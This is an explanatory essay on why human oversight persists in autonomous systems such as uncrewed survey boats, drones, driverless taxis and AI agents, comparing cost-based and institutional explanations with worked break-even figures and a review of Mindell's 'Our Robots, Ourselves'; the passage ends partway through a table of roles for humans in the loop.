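# Why human oversight persists in autonomous systems: cost and institutional explanations

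## What human oversight of an autonomous system consists of

Human oversight of an autonomous system consists of deciding what the system is for, watching it run, stepping in when it fails and answering for what it produces. Autonomous systems, which can act without moment-to-moment control, include survey boats, Mars rovers, military drones, driverless taxis and software agents that write code. Engineers have promised for decades that some of these systems would soon need no staff, but people still staff them. Scholars and engineers disagree about why, partly because they have different groups of staff in mind.

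### One survey, from request to chart

In late 2023 the UK Hydrographic Office, which produces nautical charts, hired the company XOCEAN to survey 2,218 square kilometres at Haddock Bank with small uncrewed boats. The bank lies 30 to 60 nautical miles south-west of the Isles of Scilly, under 100 to 120 metres of water. The fullest description of the survey is *Autonomous bathymetric survey in the UK Atlantic*, an unsigned trade article in Hydro International that reads like XOCEAN's own account.

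The client specified in advance that it wanted sonar coverage of the whole area, a closer look at 53 charted wrecks, and depths accurate to Order 1a, an international standard meant for harbours, their approaches and busy coastal waters. XOCEAN's planners then used past weather records to work out how many boats the deadline required, and settled on five. The plan came to more than 10,000 kilometres of survey lines over 100 days of data collection, in winter, in waves that routinely reached 3.5 metres.

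XOCEAN's survey boats had nobody on board. Pilots and surveyors followed them from shore around the clock by satellite, according to *Plotting a safe course for autonomous vessels* (2024), an account by XOCEAN's client, the UK Hydrographic Office. After the first pass, XOCEAN resupplied the boats and sent them back to fill gaps and go over the wrecks. Its staff then processed the soundings and gave them to the Hydrographic Office, which uses them to map the seabed for ships.

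This job involves four kinds of work. *Tasking* is deciding what the machine will do, where, when and within what limits. The Hydrographic Office and XOCEAN's planners shared this work. *Execution* is carrying out the task moment by moment, which for a survey boat means holding a straight line in a swell while the sonar runs. *Monitoring* is following the machine's state and stepping in when it fails or signals for help. *Delivery* is passing the results to the people who check, use and answer for them. In hydrography, delivery is a trade in itself. *Hydrography*, a chapter in a navigation handbook, describes cartography as the last step in a long process that turns raw data into a chart a mariner can use.

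American surveys involve the same work. According to *Hydrographic Surveys Contract Vehicle*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), six companies hold contracts with the agency worth up to $450 million over five years. NOAA tasks them through fixed-price orders against that sum, and its survey manual (NOAA, 2022) left the details of each area to written Project Instructions. In May 2026 one of the six contractors, Woolpert (2026), announced its first "fully uncrewed" offshore survey, off Pensacola, Florida. The two boats have no one aboard, but a partner company, Chance Maritime, pilots them. Woolpert's hydrographers run the survey remotely from several time zones, and a processing team prepares the data. NOAA and its partners will use the maps to help restore deep-sea habitats damaged by the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

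"Autonomous" is just as narrow a word, usually describing execution alone. The Log, a boating newspaper, reports that NOAA's new uncrewed vessels can run under direct human control, under semi-autonomous control with collision avoidance and course tracking, or fully autonomously in certain situations. These settings concern who steers. Spatial Source's *Autonomous survey vessel commissioned in WA* says a 12-metre Australian boat is equipped to conduct 90% of its missions autonomously, but that figure leaves out whoever chose the area of sea for its 42-day mission. Sometimes the word covers even less, as when Hydro International used "autonomous" in the title of an article about boats that pilots operated from shore.

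### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's position in an autonomous system as *in the loop*, *on the loop* or *out of the loop*, but they use these terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. A human in the loop must act or approve before the machine can continue, so the system produces nothing without that person. The paper compares this position to a gate. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can step in. The paper compares this position to a switch, which can redirect the process but isn't needed to keep it running. When a person is out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

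These labels apply to individual decisions, so one person can have several at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Its driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for emergency braking. The driver still has some influence over braking if they can set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. In the survey's terms, this is part of tasking because it sets the limits within which the machine will act.

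A person who watches a machine all night and never intervenes is still in the loop if the machine needs their sign-off, however routine. Otherwise, their watching made no difference to that night's output, though it would have if something had gone wrong. Jobs like this are not new. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

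Some definitions of the loop are much broader. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gives the human two functions, catching the machine's mistakes and being someone who can be held accountable for them. Because of the second function, it counts programmers in a car's multi-year development cycle as part of a "much slower loop". This definition is reasonable for deciding who takes the blame, but it puts a human in the loop of nearly every machine ever built, so it doesn't help distinguish a taxi with a driver from one without.

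### Supervisory control and the ten-step scale

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, gave the standard description of how people oversee an autonomous system. In *supervisory control*, by the definition Rahwan quotes, one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "closes an autonomous control loop" with the physical task.

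An example program from Sheridan's laboratory in the late 1970s used a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered commands to grip the nut, turn it half a circle, and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, and the computer went back and turned it again. If the pull met less, the nut was free and control returned to the operator, who could also interrupt the program at any point by pulling on the control stick. Because the rapid feedback stayed at the arm, a slow link to the operator would delay the next command without disrupting the movement, which is a large part of the method's appeal under water and in space.

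From the same research came a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, graded the ways in which a person and a computer might share a task. Later writers usually condense their long table to ten lines:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
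| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the person |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

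Baum and Laux point out that the steps between levels are uneven, although they look even. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, whereas at level 6 it proceeds unless the person objects.

A more serious difficulty is that the scale grades a single decision, so one number cannot describe a whole system. Suppose a survey boat holds its line, avoids other ships and reports each manoeuvre afterwards, which puts its steering at level 7. That rating would be the same whether a government agency or a piece of software picked Haddock Bank, and whether a hydrographer spent a month cleaning the soundings or a program did so in an hour. It also does not show how much monitoring goes on, because the pilot who receives the reports may be watching closely or asleep. The boat could be at level 7 for steering, level 1 for the choice of seabed and level 5 for the release of the chart, and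 an average of those levels would not describe any of the three decisions.

Sheridan came to a similar view, that one number was too few to describe a system's automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and gives each of these four types its own level. The types are stages within a task, so they do not line up with tasking, execution, monitoring and delivery. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The surveyors who once went to sea with the sonar and now watch it from a desk are a fair example.

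### What it means to say that people persist

"Persist" has at least three meanings, so two people can draw different conclusions from the Florida survey and both be right. One might conclude that the crew has gone, and the other that humans are as necessary as ever.

The strictest form of oversight assigns a person to every machine, as when each airliner has its own pilots. A weaker form assigns a few people to a whole fleet. The important measure is then the *supervision ratio*, the number of machines that one person on duty looks after. A survey company's representative told the trade magazine Offshore that specialists now support several projects from hubs on land instead of sailing with one vessel. Neither Hydro International nor Woolpert gives the number of boats per pilot, so readers can't tell whether five boats would have five pilots on duty or one. Those would be very different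 businesses.

In the weakest sense, human oversight means that an organisation owns or directs the machines. NOAA lists its uncrewed missions by programme, vendor, vehicle and purpose. One listed mission is to send boats from three makers into Atlantic hurricanes during the 2025–2027 seasons, mainly to improve forecasts of storm intensity. Even if those boats needed no pilots, people would still have sent them and be waiting for the data.

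The claim that people remain in autonomous systems is therefore easy or hard to refute depending on what it means. If it means that every machine needs its own person, one boat that runs safely without its own pilot disproves it. If it means that some organisation owns the machine or wants its results, almost nothing could disprove it except a machine that nobody owns and whose results nobody wants. An argument that uses evidence about cockpits to reach a conclusion about ownership has switched from the first meaning to the second.

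### How the dispute arose

In 2015 David Mindell, a historian of engineering and professor of aeronautics at MIT, published *Our Robots, Ourselves*, which drew on decades of robotics to argue that full autonomy is a myth. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) summarized his evidence that the most advanced vehicles in spaceflight, undersea exploration and air travel still had "a driver or pilot somewhere in the network". Mindell expected the same of cars. "Somewhere in the network" could cover a pilot in the cockpit or one technician ashore overseeing twenty boats. Mindell also used Sheridan's scale to praise the Apollo spacecraft for coming "closer to the perfect 5", a single rating for the whole voyage to the moon.

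That December, in *Missing Engagement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complained that he had looked over dozens of reviews from the 75 days since Mindell's book was published without finding one thoughtful response from anyone who expected rapid automation. Hanson wrote that such people might think the past is no guide to the future, but that more probably intellectuals on such subjects market their own views and ignore rival ones. Hanson was himself sceptical of rapid automation and thought Mindell had supported the case for scepticism expertly.

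Several comments on the Overcoming Bias post were economic. One said that removing an airline pilot saves little, while removing the driver of a car would be worth a great deal. Another reader said that airliners could already fly themselves, but that pilots stay because the automation has no safe way to fail. Someone else noted that passengers must still put themselves and their luggage into an automated car, so calling it fully automated means nothing until the speaker says where the system ends.

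Specialists are the trained people whose work a machine might take over. Mindell's book and the replies to Hanson contain rough versions of two explanations for why they remain. The *cost explanation* is that automating their part of the work costs more than it saves. The *institutional explanation* is that human organisations set the machine's aims, receive its reports and make the rules it falls under. The reader who worried about safe failure had a third in mind, the *reliability explanation*, which is that no available machine does the specialists' part well enough at any acceptable price.

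## The cost explanation: specialists are not yet worth automating

Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias only sketched the cost explanation, but researchers at MIT have since put numbers on parts of it.

### Pilots, drivers and submarines

The reader who said that removing an airline pilot saves little believed that airliners could already fly without one, but that airlines have no incentive to find "socially tolerable ways" of doing so. In a hypothetical example, two pilots who together cost $400 an hour on a flight with 160 passengers add $2.50 an hour to the cost of carrying each passenger. A taxi driver who costs $25 an hour adds the full $25 to the cost of carrying one passenger.

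Driverless cars could also bring gains beyond saving the driver's wage. The same reader expected enormous value from carrying people who can't drive. Another predicted that shared driverless cars would end the need to own a car, since a single vehicle could easily be on the road for ten or more hours a day. A car used that much spreads the cost of its sensors and software over far more hours than one that sits in a garage.

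Someone else called the economics of self-driving cars "vastly different" from those of underwater robots and spacecraft, and asked why this wasn't a strong argument against comparing them. This is a fair challenge to Mindell, because much of his evidence came from fields with few machines, where a company that automated the pilots would save only a few salaries. If those pilots kept their jobs for so long because of cost, we can't infer much from that about taxi drivers.

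### The break-even condition

Suppose that every machine has its own specialist, who costs *w* dollars an hour. Automating the specialist's work pays when

*F*/(*T*·*N*·*H*) + *m* + *w*/*k* + *d* < *w*

The left side is the hourly cost of a machine's work after automation, excluding what the machine already cost to run. *F* is the cost of developing the automation. It is spread over the *T*·*N*·*H* hours worked by a fleet of *N* machines that each run *H* hours a year for *T* years. Running the automation costs *m* an hour for things such as extra sensors, computing and maintenance. With a supervision ratio of *k*, supervision costs *w*/*k* an hour for each machine, assuming that supervisors earn what specialists did.

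The last term, *d*, is the added expected loss per hour, mostly from accidents. It is negative if the machine is safer than the person. One of Hanson's readers made this point against Mindell, who had said in an interview that Google's approach to driverless cars required solving the problem perfectly. The reader noted that motor vehicles killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, and argued that driverless cars that killed 100 a year would be imperfect but clearly worth having.

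Whether automating a specialist saves money depends heavily on the size of the fleet. In a hypothetical example, a company has ten survey vehicles that each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, and automating their pilots would cost $50 million to develop. Spread over the fleet's 200,000 working hours, development would cost $250 an hour, while a pilot costs $100 an hour. Automation would therefore cost more than the pilots even if computing, supervision and accidents cost nothing. To break even on development alone, the company would need 25 vehicles or would have to cut the development cost to $20 million.

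In the second case, a company spends $20 billion on development, 400 times as much as the survey company, and runs 50,000 taxis for 4,000 hours a year each, also for ten years. The taxis will work two billion hours in total, so development costs $10 per hour, compared with $25 for a driver. The $15 difference has to cover running costs, supervision and any added accidents. Taxi driving is therefore the job worth automating, even though it is the harder engineering problem, provided that someone can raise the money. The formula leaves out the return investors would want on $20 billion spent before the first fare.

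### Why the last supervisors stay

The same arithmetic applies to supervisors. The table shows how much the taxi company saves as each supervisor takes on more taxis, starting from the driver's $25 wage.

| Taxis per person on duty | Cost per taxi-hour | Saving over the previous row | Saving over two billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | – | – |
| 2 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25 billion |
| 10 | $2.50 | $10.00 | $20 billion |
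| 40 | $0.63 | $1.88 | $3.75 billion |
| No supervisors | $0 | $0.63 | $1.25 billion |

When each person supervises 40 taxis, the company has already saved 97.5% of the wage bill. Removing the remaining supervisors would save about $0.63 per taxi per hour, so it is worthwhile only if the extra engineering, running and accident costs are lower than that. If the supervisors prevent at least 13 accidents a year that would cost $10 million each, they are worth more than their pay. Based on cost alone, we would expect a small staff to remain, and real driverless-taxi fleets do keep remote staff.

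The prediction may not hold for much larger fleets. Removing the supervisors would save $12.5 billion in a fleet ten times larger, rather than $1.25 billion, and that might make the engineering worthwhile. The cost explanation therefore implies that operators should employ fewer supervisors as fleets grow, and it gives no reason why any should be permanent.

### What rare situations cost

The engineering for that last step is expensive because the specialist's remaining work is handling unusual events. In the interview that Hanson's reader quoted, Mindell cited a knocked-over stop sign and a broken traffic light, which human drivers "muddle through".

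Engineers need recorded examples of a situation to train and test software on it, and rare situations produce few. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they need 100 examples. If the situation arises once in a thousand hours of driving, they need 100,000 hours to collect them. If it arises once in a million hours, they need 100 million. The 50,000 taxis would drive that much in six months, while the ten survey vehicles would take 5,000 years. Engineers can stage or simulate some events instead, but that also costs money, and they have to think of the event first.

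The saving from automating a situation also shrinks as the situation gets rarer. Suppose a remote supervisor spends ten minutes on each instance, at a cost of about $4. Over the fleet's ten years, a situation that arises once in a thousand hours would occur two million times and take up about $8 million of supervisors' time. One that arises once in a million hours would occur 2,000 times and take up about $8,000. Spending $1 million on automation would make sense for the first situation but not the second. If there are thousands of different rare situations, automating them raises *F* steeply but saves little more in wages.

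This reasoning depends on the machine being able to detect trouble and wait somewhere safe until a person helps. A taxi can often do this by pulling over, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air. Where waiting is impossible, an unsolved situation can cause an accident instead of just taking up a few minutes of a supervisor's time, so *d* rises and the company may have to keep a specialist at the controls.

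*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of why firms stop short of full automation. A firm in the model chooses how accurate an AI system should be, pays for the data and training this requires, and pays workers to settle whatever the system leaves uncertain. Each gain in accuracy requires more data, more training or a larger model than the previous gain did. The firm stops when the next gain would cost more than the wages it would save.

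That point often comes before full automation, and Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome", not just a stage on the way to full automation. They also find that when many firms share one system, those that adopt it usually leave only a small part of the task to workers, much as the taxi company did. The "long-run" part of the claim is less secure, because if the price of accuracy falls at every level, the firm will automate more of the task before it stops, and the workers' share will shrink even if it never quite disappears.

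### Which visual tasks were worth automating

The best-known attempt to compare the costs of people and machines across a whole economy is *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers. It examines how much of the work that people do by eye would be cheaper for American firms to automate. Earlier researchers had mostly counted the tasks that AI might conceivably do, without asking whether anyone would pay for it.

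The team searched a US government database of occupations and found 414 visual tasks in non-farm businesses, such as checking products for defects. It surveyed people familiar with the tasks about the accuracy each one required. It then estimated what it would cost to build a computer vision system with that accuracy and run it for five years, and compared this with what a firm pays its workers for the same task.

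Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking by eye that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6% of the bakers' duties, so a system that took over the checking would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. The researchers estimated that a typical system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Even a "bare-bones" system, which assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, would cost $122,840 a year to maintain, almost nine times what the bakery would save.

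Most firms resembled the bakery. Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses, and firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks making up only 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay. The 23% would rise to 49% with bare-bones costs, and to 88% if a single system could do each task for the entire economy.

The gap between 23% and 88% strongly supports the cost explanation. Svanberg and colleagues assumed throughout that the machine was as accurate as the worker, so the gap comes from the number of workers over whom one system's fixed costs are spread (*N* in the break-even condition), not from a difference in ability. They doubted that firms would reach that scale soon, because a supplier must win over many separate customers and a system that reads X-rays for broken bones may not read ultrasounds for cancer.

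The result still describes what a cost-minimising firm would do, which may differ from what firms did. The team's measures explained only about 11% of the variation in unemployment risk by occupation from 2010 to 2020, though this was slightly more than any rival measure explained.

Some of the inputs also rested on little evidence. The engineering costs came from one case study of a project that predicted time series, not a vision project. About 40% of the tasks required accuracy above 95%, and the team had no cost data for that range, so it had to extrapolate. Changing the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the share worth automating above 33%, so the broad finding doesn't depend on any one of them.

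The 23% figure is now mainly of historical interest. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it from 2022 wages and 2023 cloud prices, and assumed that most firms would have to adapt a general model to their own task. They recognised that better general models would reduce this work, but doubted that such models would replace specialised ones entirely. A firm that can rent a model that already recognises mouldy flour is closer to the bare-bones case. In Li and colleagues' newer model, the share worth automating at the firm level is about 11%, mostly through partial automation. The two models differ too much to treat the drop from 23% as a trend.

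Svanberg and colleagues also calculated how quickly more tasks would become worth automating as costs fell. A task's value to a firm ranges from less than $1,000 to more than $100 million, so costs have to fall exponentially for the automated share to grow at a steady rate. If systems became 50% cheaper every year, half of the visual work would be worth automating by 2026. If they became 10% cheaper every year, less than half would be worth automating by 2042.

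### How prices have moved since

Later studies of AI prices mostly cover language models, whose suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Some have found that prices fell by much more than 50% a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark, a standard test, by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the token price at the time. The prices date from April 2024 to November 2025, and the benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics and software engineering. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level. The software engineering result has the least data, with 21 prices from 19 models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest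 to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and used more tokens to reason. A company will pay much less this year for what last year's best model could do, but if its task needs the newest model, it may pay more than it would have paid for the best model a year earlier. The hardest part of a specialist's job is likely to need the newest model.

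In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall in token prices. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability estimated from benchmark scores, and calculated how the price of a token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, this adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. Half of the decline came in two months, when more capable models arrived at prices similar to those of older models. The adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

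By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that prices were falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, Epoch's estimate follows the cheapest way of reaching a given level of performance, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A company that switches to the cheapest suitable model every few months will therefore see prices fall much faster than one that stays with the same supplier.

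An employer comparing a machine with a specialist needs to know the price of a finished task, because cheaper tokens may not save money if the model uses ten times as many. Zhu's data can't show whether that price has risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and a revision of the paper withdrew its earlier result on the price per task.

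Even the steepest of these falls mainly reduces *m*, which was often small already. Svanberg and colleagues' figures imply that running a vision system cost about 40 cents for each hour of labour it replaced, while the bakers in their example earned about $24 an hour. Free computing would barely change that comparison. It also wouldn't make it worthwhile to automate the ten survey vehicles, because the development cost alone was too high. Cheaper AI helps most where a company can use a ready-made model and avoid the development work, or where the model has to run for so long that computing becomes the main expense.

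The second case applies to AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that well-known charts showing agents completing longer and longer tasks leave out what the agents' work costs. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a simple model in which the cost of each success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's pay grows only in proportion to it.

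Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks and its chance of success halves with every further hour. It completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about one in a thousand ten-hour tasks. An employer charged for every attempt would therefore pay for about a thousand attempts to get one ten-hour task completed. If the price of an attempt fell by 90%, the longest task worth giving the agent would be only 3.3 hours longer. *Agent economics* concludes that an agent's reliability matters far more than its price.

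The model puts agents at a disadvantage by assuming that every attempt starts from the beginning. An employer can instead divide a long task into short ones and have someone check each piece, although the checking gives the specialist work again. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* counters Ord's broader worry about running costs by arguing that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a task that is too expensive for an agent today may soon be affordable.

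### What counts as a cost

A critic could object that a broad enough definition of "cost" makes the cost explanation impossible to refute. The fine for flying without a legally required pilot would be a cost, and so would the fares lost if passengers refused to board, or the lawsuit that a company's lawyers fear. Any specialist still on the job would then be taken as proof that removing that person must have cost too much.

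The cost explanation can be refuted by evidence only if it is limited to the costs of engineering, running the machine, wages and accidents, and leaves out costs that exist only because a rule requires a person. If a licence requires a human operator, for example, neither the operator's required pay nor the fine for breaking the rule can explain why the operator is there. The explanation must also leave out fares lost because passengers prefer a human pilot. The reader who wrote of "socially tolerable ways" to remove pilots therefore went beyond cost in this sense.

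Liability is harder to classify. Compensation for an injury is an accident cost and belongs in *d*, as does the part of an insurance premium that pays for expected claims. But if courts awarded twice as much for an injury caused by a machine as for the same injury caused by a driver, the extra money would reflect how the law treats machines, since the injury is no worse. The consistent approach is to price the same injury equally, whoever caused it. Similarly, only some distrust belongs in *d*. An engineer's fear that the software will crash the car is a forecast of accidents, so it counts to the extent that the forecast is sound, but a general dislike of driverless cars does not count.

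Costs and rules may still influence each other, but the narrower definition makes the cost explanation falsifiable. If a company kept its supervisors even though running its fleet without them would be cheaper, including the cost of accidents, it would have to be keeping them for some other reason.

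## The institutional explanation: machines take tasks from people and answer to them

People give every autonomous system its tasks, monitor it and receive its results, so it always works inside a human system, whatever the specialists cost. The blog review *'Our Robots, Ourselves' by David Mindell* (2016) says it is "to spectacularly miss the point" to argue, as someone did after the book came out, that full autonomy is possible in principle and that specialists remain only because automating their work has not yet proved cost-effective.

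The reply conflates setting a machine's task, using what it produces, and watching it in between. A machine does need somebody to do the first two, but it doesn't follow that anybody has to watch it work. Mindell's own argument is longer and, in parts, more cautious.

### Mindell's three myths

In a talk at Google in October 2015, Mindell read aloud the three myths that the book's first chapter rejects. One is the *myth of linear progress*, the idea that technology moves from human operation on site, to remote control, to full autonomy. Engineers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, where he once worked, had expected undersea vehicles to develop that way, but some of the newest were hybrids that switched between remote and autonomous control.

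Mindell told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated than NASA's mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced. The engineers of the Apollo computer at first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home. They ended up with many controls, and a better computer let the astronauts control the landing more precisely.

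Mindell argues that automation usually makes a task more complex, and either adds to the work or moves it to someone else. This contradicts the *myth of replacement*, the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* that automation does not reduce the need for manpower, because operators take on additional tasks such as monitoring.

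People do some of the work before the machine starts. Mindell described programming as putting people's intentions, and their picture of the world, into software that runs later. One car in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless-vehicle race organised by the Pentagon's research agency, had 1,300 parameters that people set by hand. Mindell said that if a car's computer overrules its driver, the judgment of what is dangerous has passed to a group that met six months earlier. That group couldn't see the road, though its members were probably rested and had time to think.

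The *myth of full autonomy* is the idea that robots can operate entirely on their own, today or in the future. Mindell writes in *Our Robots, Ourselves* that automation "transforms but does not eliminate" human involvement (quoted in Hathaway's review of the same title). He finds a "wrapper of human control" around every apparently autonomous system, and calls a machine that operates with no human direction useless.

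This last claim rests on what "useful" means, while the rest of Mindell's case rests on history. He told Dizikes that he was not arguing from first principles, because he had 40 years' worth of examples. At Google, when someone asked whether his view would still hold in 20 years, he said that he could be wrong. New machines could overturn the historical argument, but no example could disprove his claim about the useless machine, because any machine that served somebody's purpose would count as having human direction. Hathaway does not distinguish between the two arguments in summarising Mindell as holding that human interaction "always will be" vital to automated systems.

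### Close to people, and in the middle of the scale

Mindell also argued that autonomous systems become more valuable, and harder to build, as they work closer to people. He told IEEE Spectrum that engineers had known for 20 years how to build an aircraft that takes off, avoids weather and lands by itself, but had barely begun to work out how it could do this at a busy airport, in airspace full of other people's aircraft. Most autonomous systems, he said, have to operate near human systems to be useful and economically viable.

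Mindell worked on such a case himself when he helped Aurora Flight Sciences design an autonomous cargo helicopter for the US Office of Naval Research. Marines told the designers that a ten-ton helicopter flying at them at 100 knots with no pilot would be terrifying, so the designers gave the marine on the ground a few commands, such as telling the helicopter to circle, go away or pick another landing spot. The marine had about a minute to settle the landing spot with the helicopter. The marine needed these commands however well the helicopter flew, because a good place to land might not suit the people waiting for the supplies.

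The example supports Mindell's claim that a person is still needed, but it is evidence against his claim that the person must be a specialist. The Navy required that the marine not be a pilot and need only 15 minutes of training. There was no longer a pilot, but the marine, who was the customer, still gave orders.

Mindell advised engineers to aim for a "perfect five" on Sheridan's ten-step scale. Level 5 requires human approval, but Mindell uses the term more loosely for a system that its user can move up and down the scale by switching functions on and off as the situation changes. He considers this harder to build than full autonomy, and more rewarding both socially and financially. This is mostly a recommendation about what engineers should build. It explains why people are still there only if buyers want the same thing, and Mindell told IEEE Spectrum only that he was "hoping" the future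 he argued for would come about.

### What the Pentagon's advisers wrote

Mindell cites the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, for the view that no system is fully autonomous. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the board's task force did write that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is, and that humans supervise all systems to some degree.

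The task force was trying to calm commanders. It believed the word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this fear was holding the technology back. Its main conclusion was that the armed forces used autonomy too little. For instance, they underused automatic take-off and landing, which already worked. The task force hoped better designs would reduce manpower and let one person operate several vehicles.

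The Defense Science Board also reported that 170 people commonly supported a single drone patrol. The military had planned for 20 patrols but then demanded 85, around the clock, which was more than the designers had allowed for. The need for most of those 170 people therefore doesn't show that machines will always require so many staff. The task force treated high manpower as a symptom of poor design, which is closer to the reliability explanation.

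The report is also hard to reconcile with a "perfect five". The task force told the Department of Defense to abandon "levels of autonomy", in part because one level can't describe a whole mission. The task force wanted something close to the adjustable system Mindell describes, but a number on Sheridan's scale is a poor name for that system.

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues built on the task force's findings in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They distinguish two senses of autonomy: *self-sufficiency*, the ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. For example, controllers let NASA's early Mars rovers do less for themselves than the rovers were capable of, because a failure would have been so expensive.

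Bradshaw and colleagues misquote the task force slightly, writing that humans supervise "all machines" where the report has "all systems". The change makes the claim stronger and less plausible. Just before the quotation, they mention a household thermostat, which works unsupervised.

Their boldest claim is that experts worked with drones, rovers and undersea vehicles for reasons beyond the machines' limitations. They write that joint work with people was "or should have been" an intrinsic part of these missions, which states a preference rather than a finding. Elsewhere they rely on a 2013 forecast that even the brightest machines would remain much narrower than people for the foreseeable future. That is a claim about ability, so it belongs to the reliability explanation. They also concede that minimising human involvement can make sense in some manufacturing jobs.

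A more durable idea in their article is the "law of stretched systems", which they take from the engineers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel. Organisations use any improvement to do more work or to work faster, so the human workload doesn't fall as much as the designers promised. For example, a military that halved the staff for each drone patrol and flew four times as many patrols would need twice the people. The supervision ratio would still have improved, and a cost-minimising company might do the same, so growth in total staff is weak evidence against the cost explanation.

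### Purpose and rule

These writers use "embedded in human systems" for two kinds of tie, which need separate arguments.

*Embedding by purpose* is the tie between a machine and people that exists because they set its aim and use its results. It rests on three premises: nobody keeps a machine running for long unless someone wants something from it, the machine can't determine what that is until someone specifies it, and the result has no value until it reaches a person who has a use for it. If all three are true, every useful machine has people at the beginning and end of its work, even if it costs nothing to run and never fails. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, even a perfectly self-sufficient machine would not be fully self-directed.

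The premises don't cover the time when the machine is working. Mindell counts landmines as autonomous weapons. Someone decides where to lay a mine and what it is for, but after that nobody has to watch it or approve what it does. A machine can therefore be embedded by purpose without having a supervisor. Similarly, purpose explains why the UK Hydrographic Office was involved in the survey of Haddock Bank, but not why XOCEAN had pilots on shift through the night.

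Purpose doesn't determine how many people are involved either. If the Hydrographic Office let software choose which stretches of seabed to survey, someone would still have told the software to keep the charts up to date. Fewer people give more general instructions with each further step of delegation, and a single executive giving one instruction would satisfy the second premise.

In *embedding by rule*, a machine is tied to a person because a law, licence, insurer or labour agreement requires one. Its premises are that such a rule exists, that operators can't or won't break it, and that it stays in force after the machine no longer needs the person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives an example from US aviation. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. The wording has been the same for decades,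 although autopilots now control the aircraft for far more of a typical flight than pilots do.

A rule can keep a specialist in a post when purpose can't, because it can require a trained person for every machine, regardless of the expense or how little there is to do. But rules are less durable than purpose, since a legislature can repeal a law and a union can sign a different agreement. An institutional explanation that depends on rules therefore needs a reason to expect those rules to last.

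### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers have many possible reasons for wanting a person involved. In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a person might fill. They use "human in the loop" to mean anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, not only someone whose approval the machine needs.

| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
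| Corrective | Catches errors, adjusts results to the individual case, counters bias |
| Resilience | Takes over in an emergency, or stops the system |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for decisions, which makes the system more legitimate |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the people whom the decision affects |
| Accountability | Takes liability or censure |
| Stand-in | Is proof that something has been done, or represents other people and human values |
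| Friction | Slows automated decisions down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence |
| Interface | Links the system to its users |

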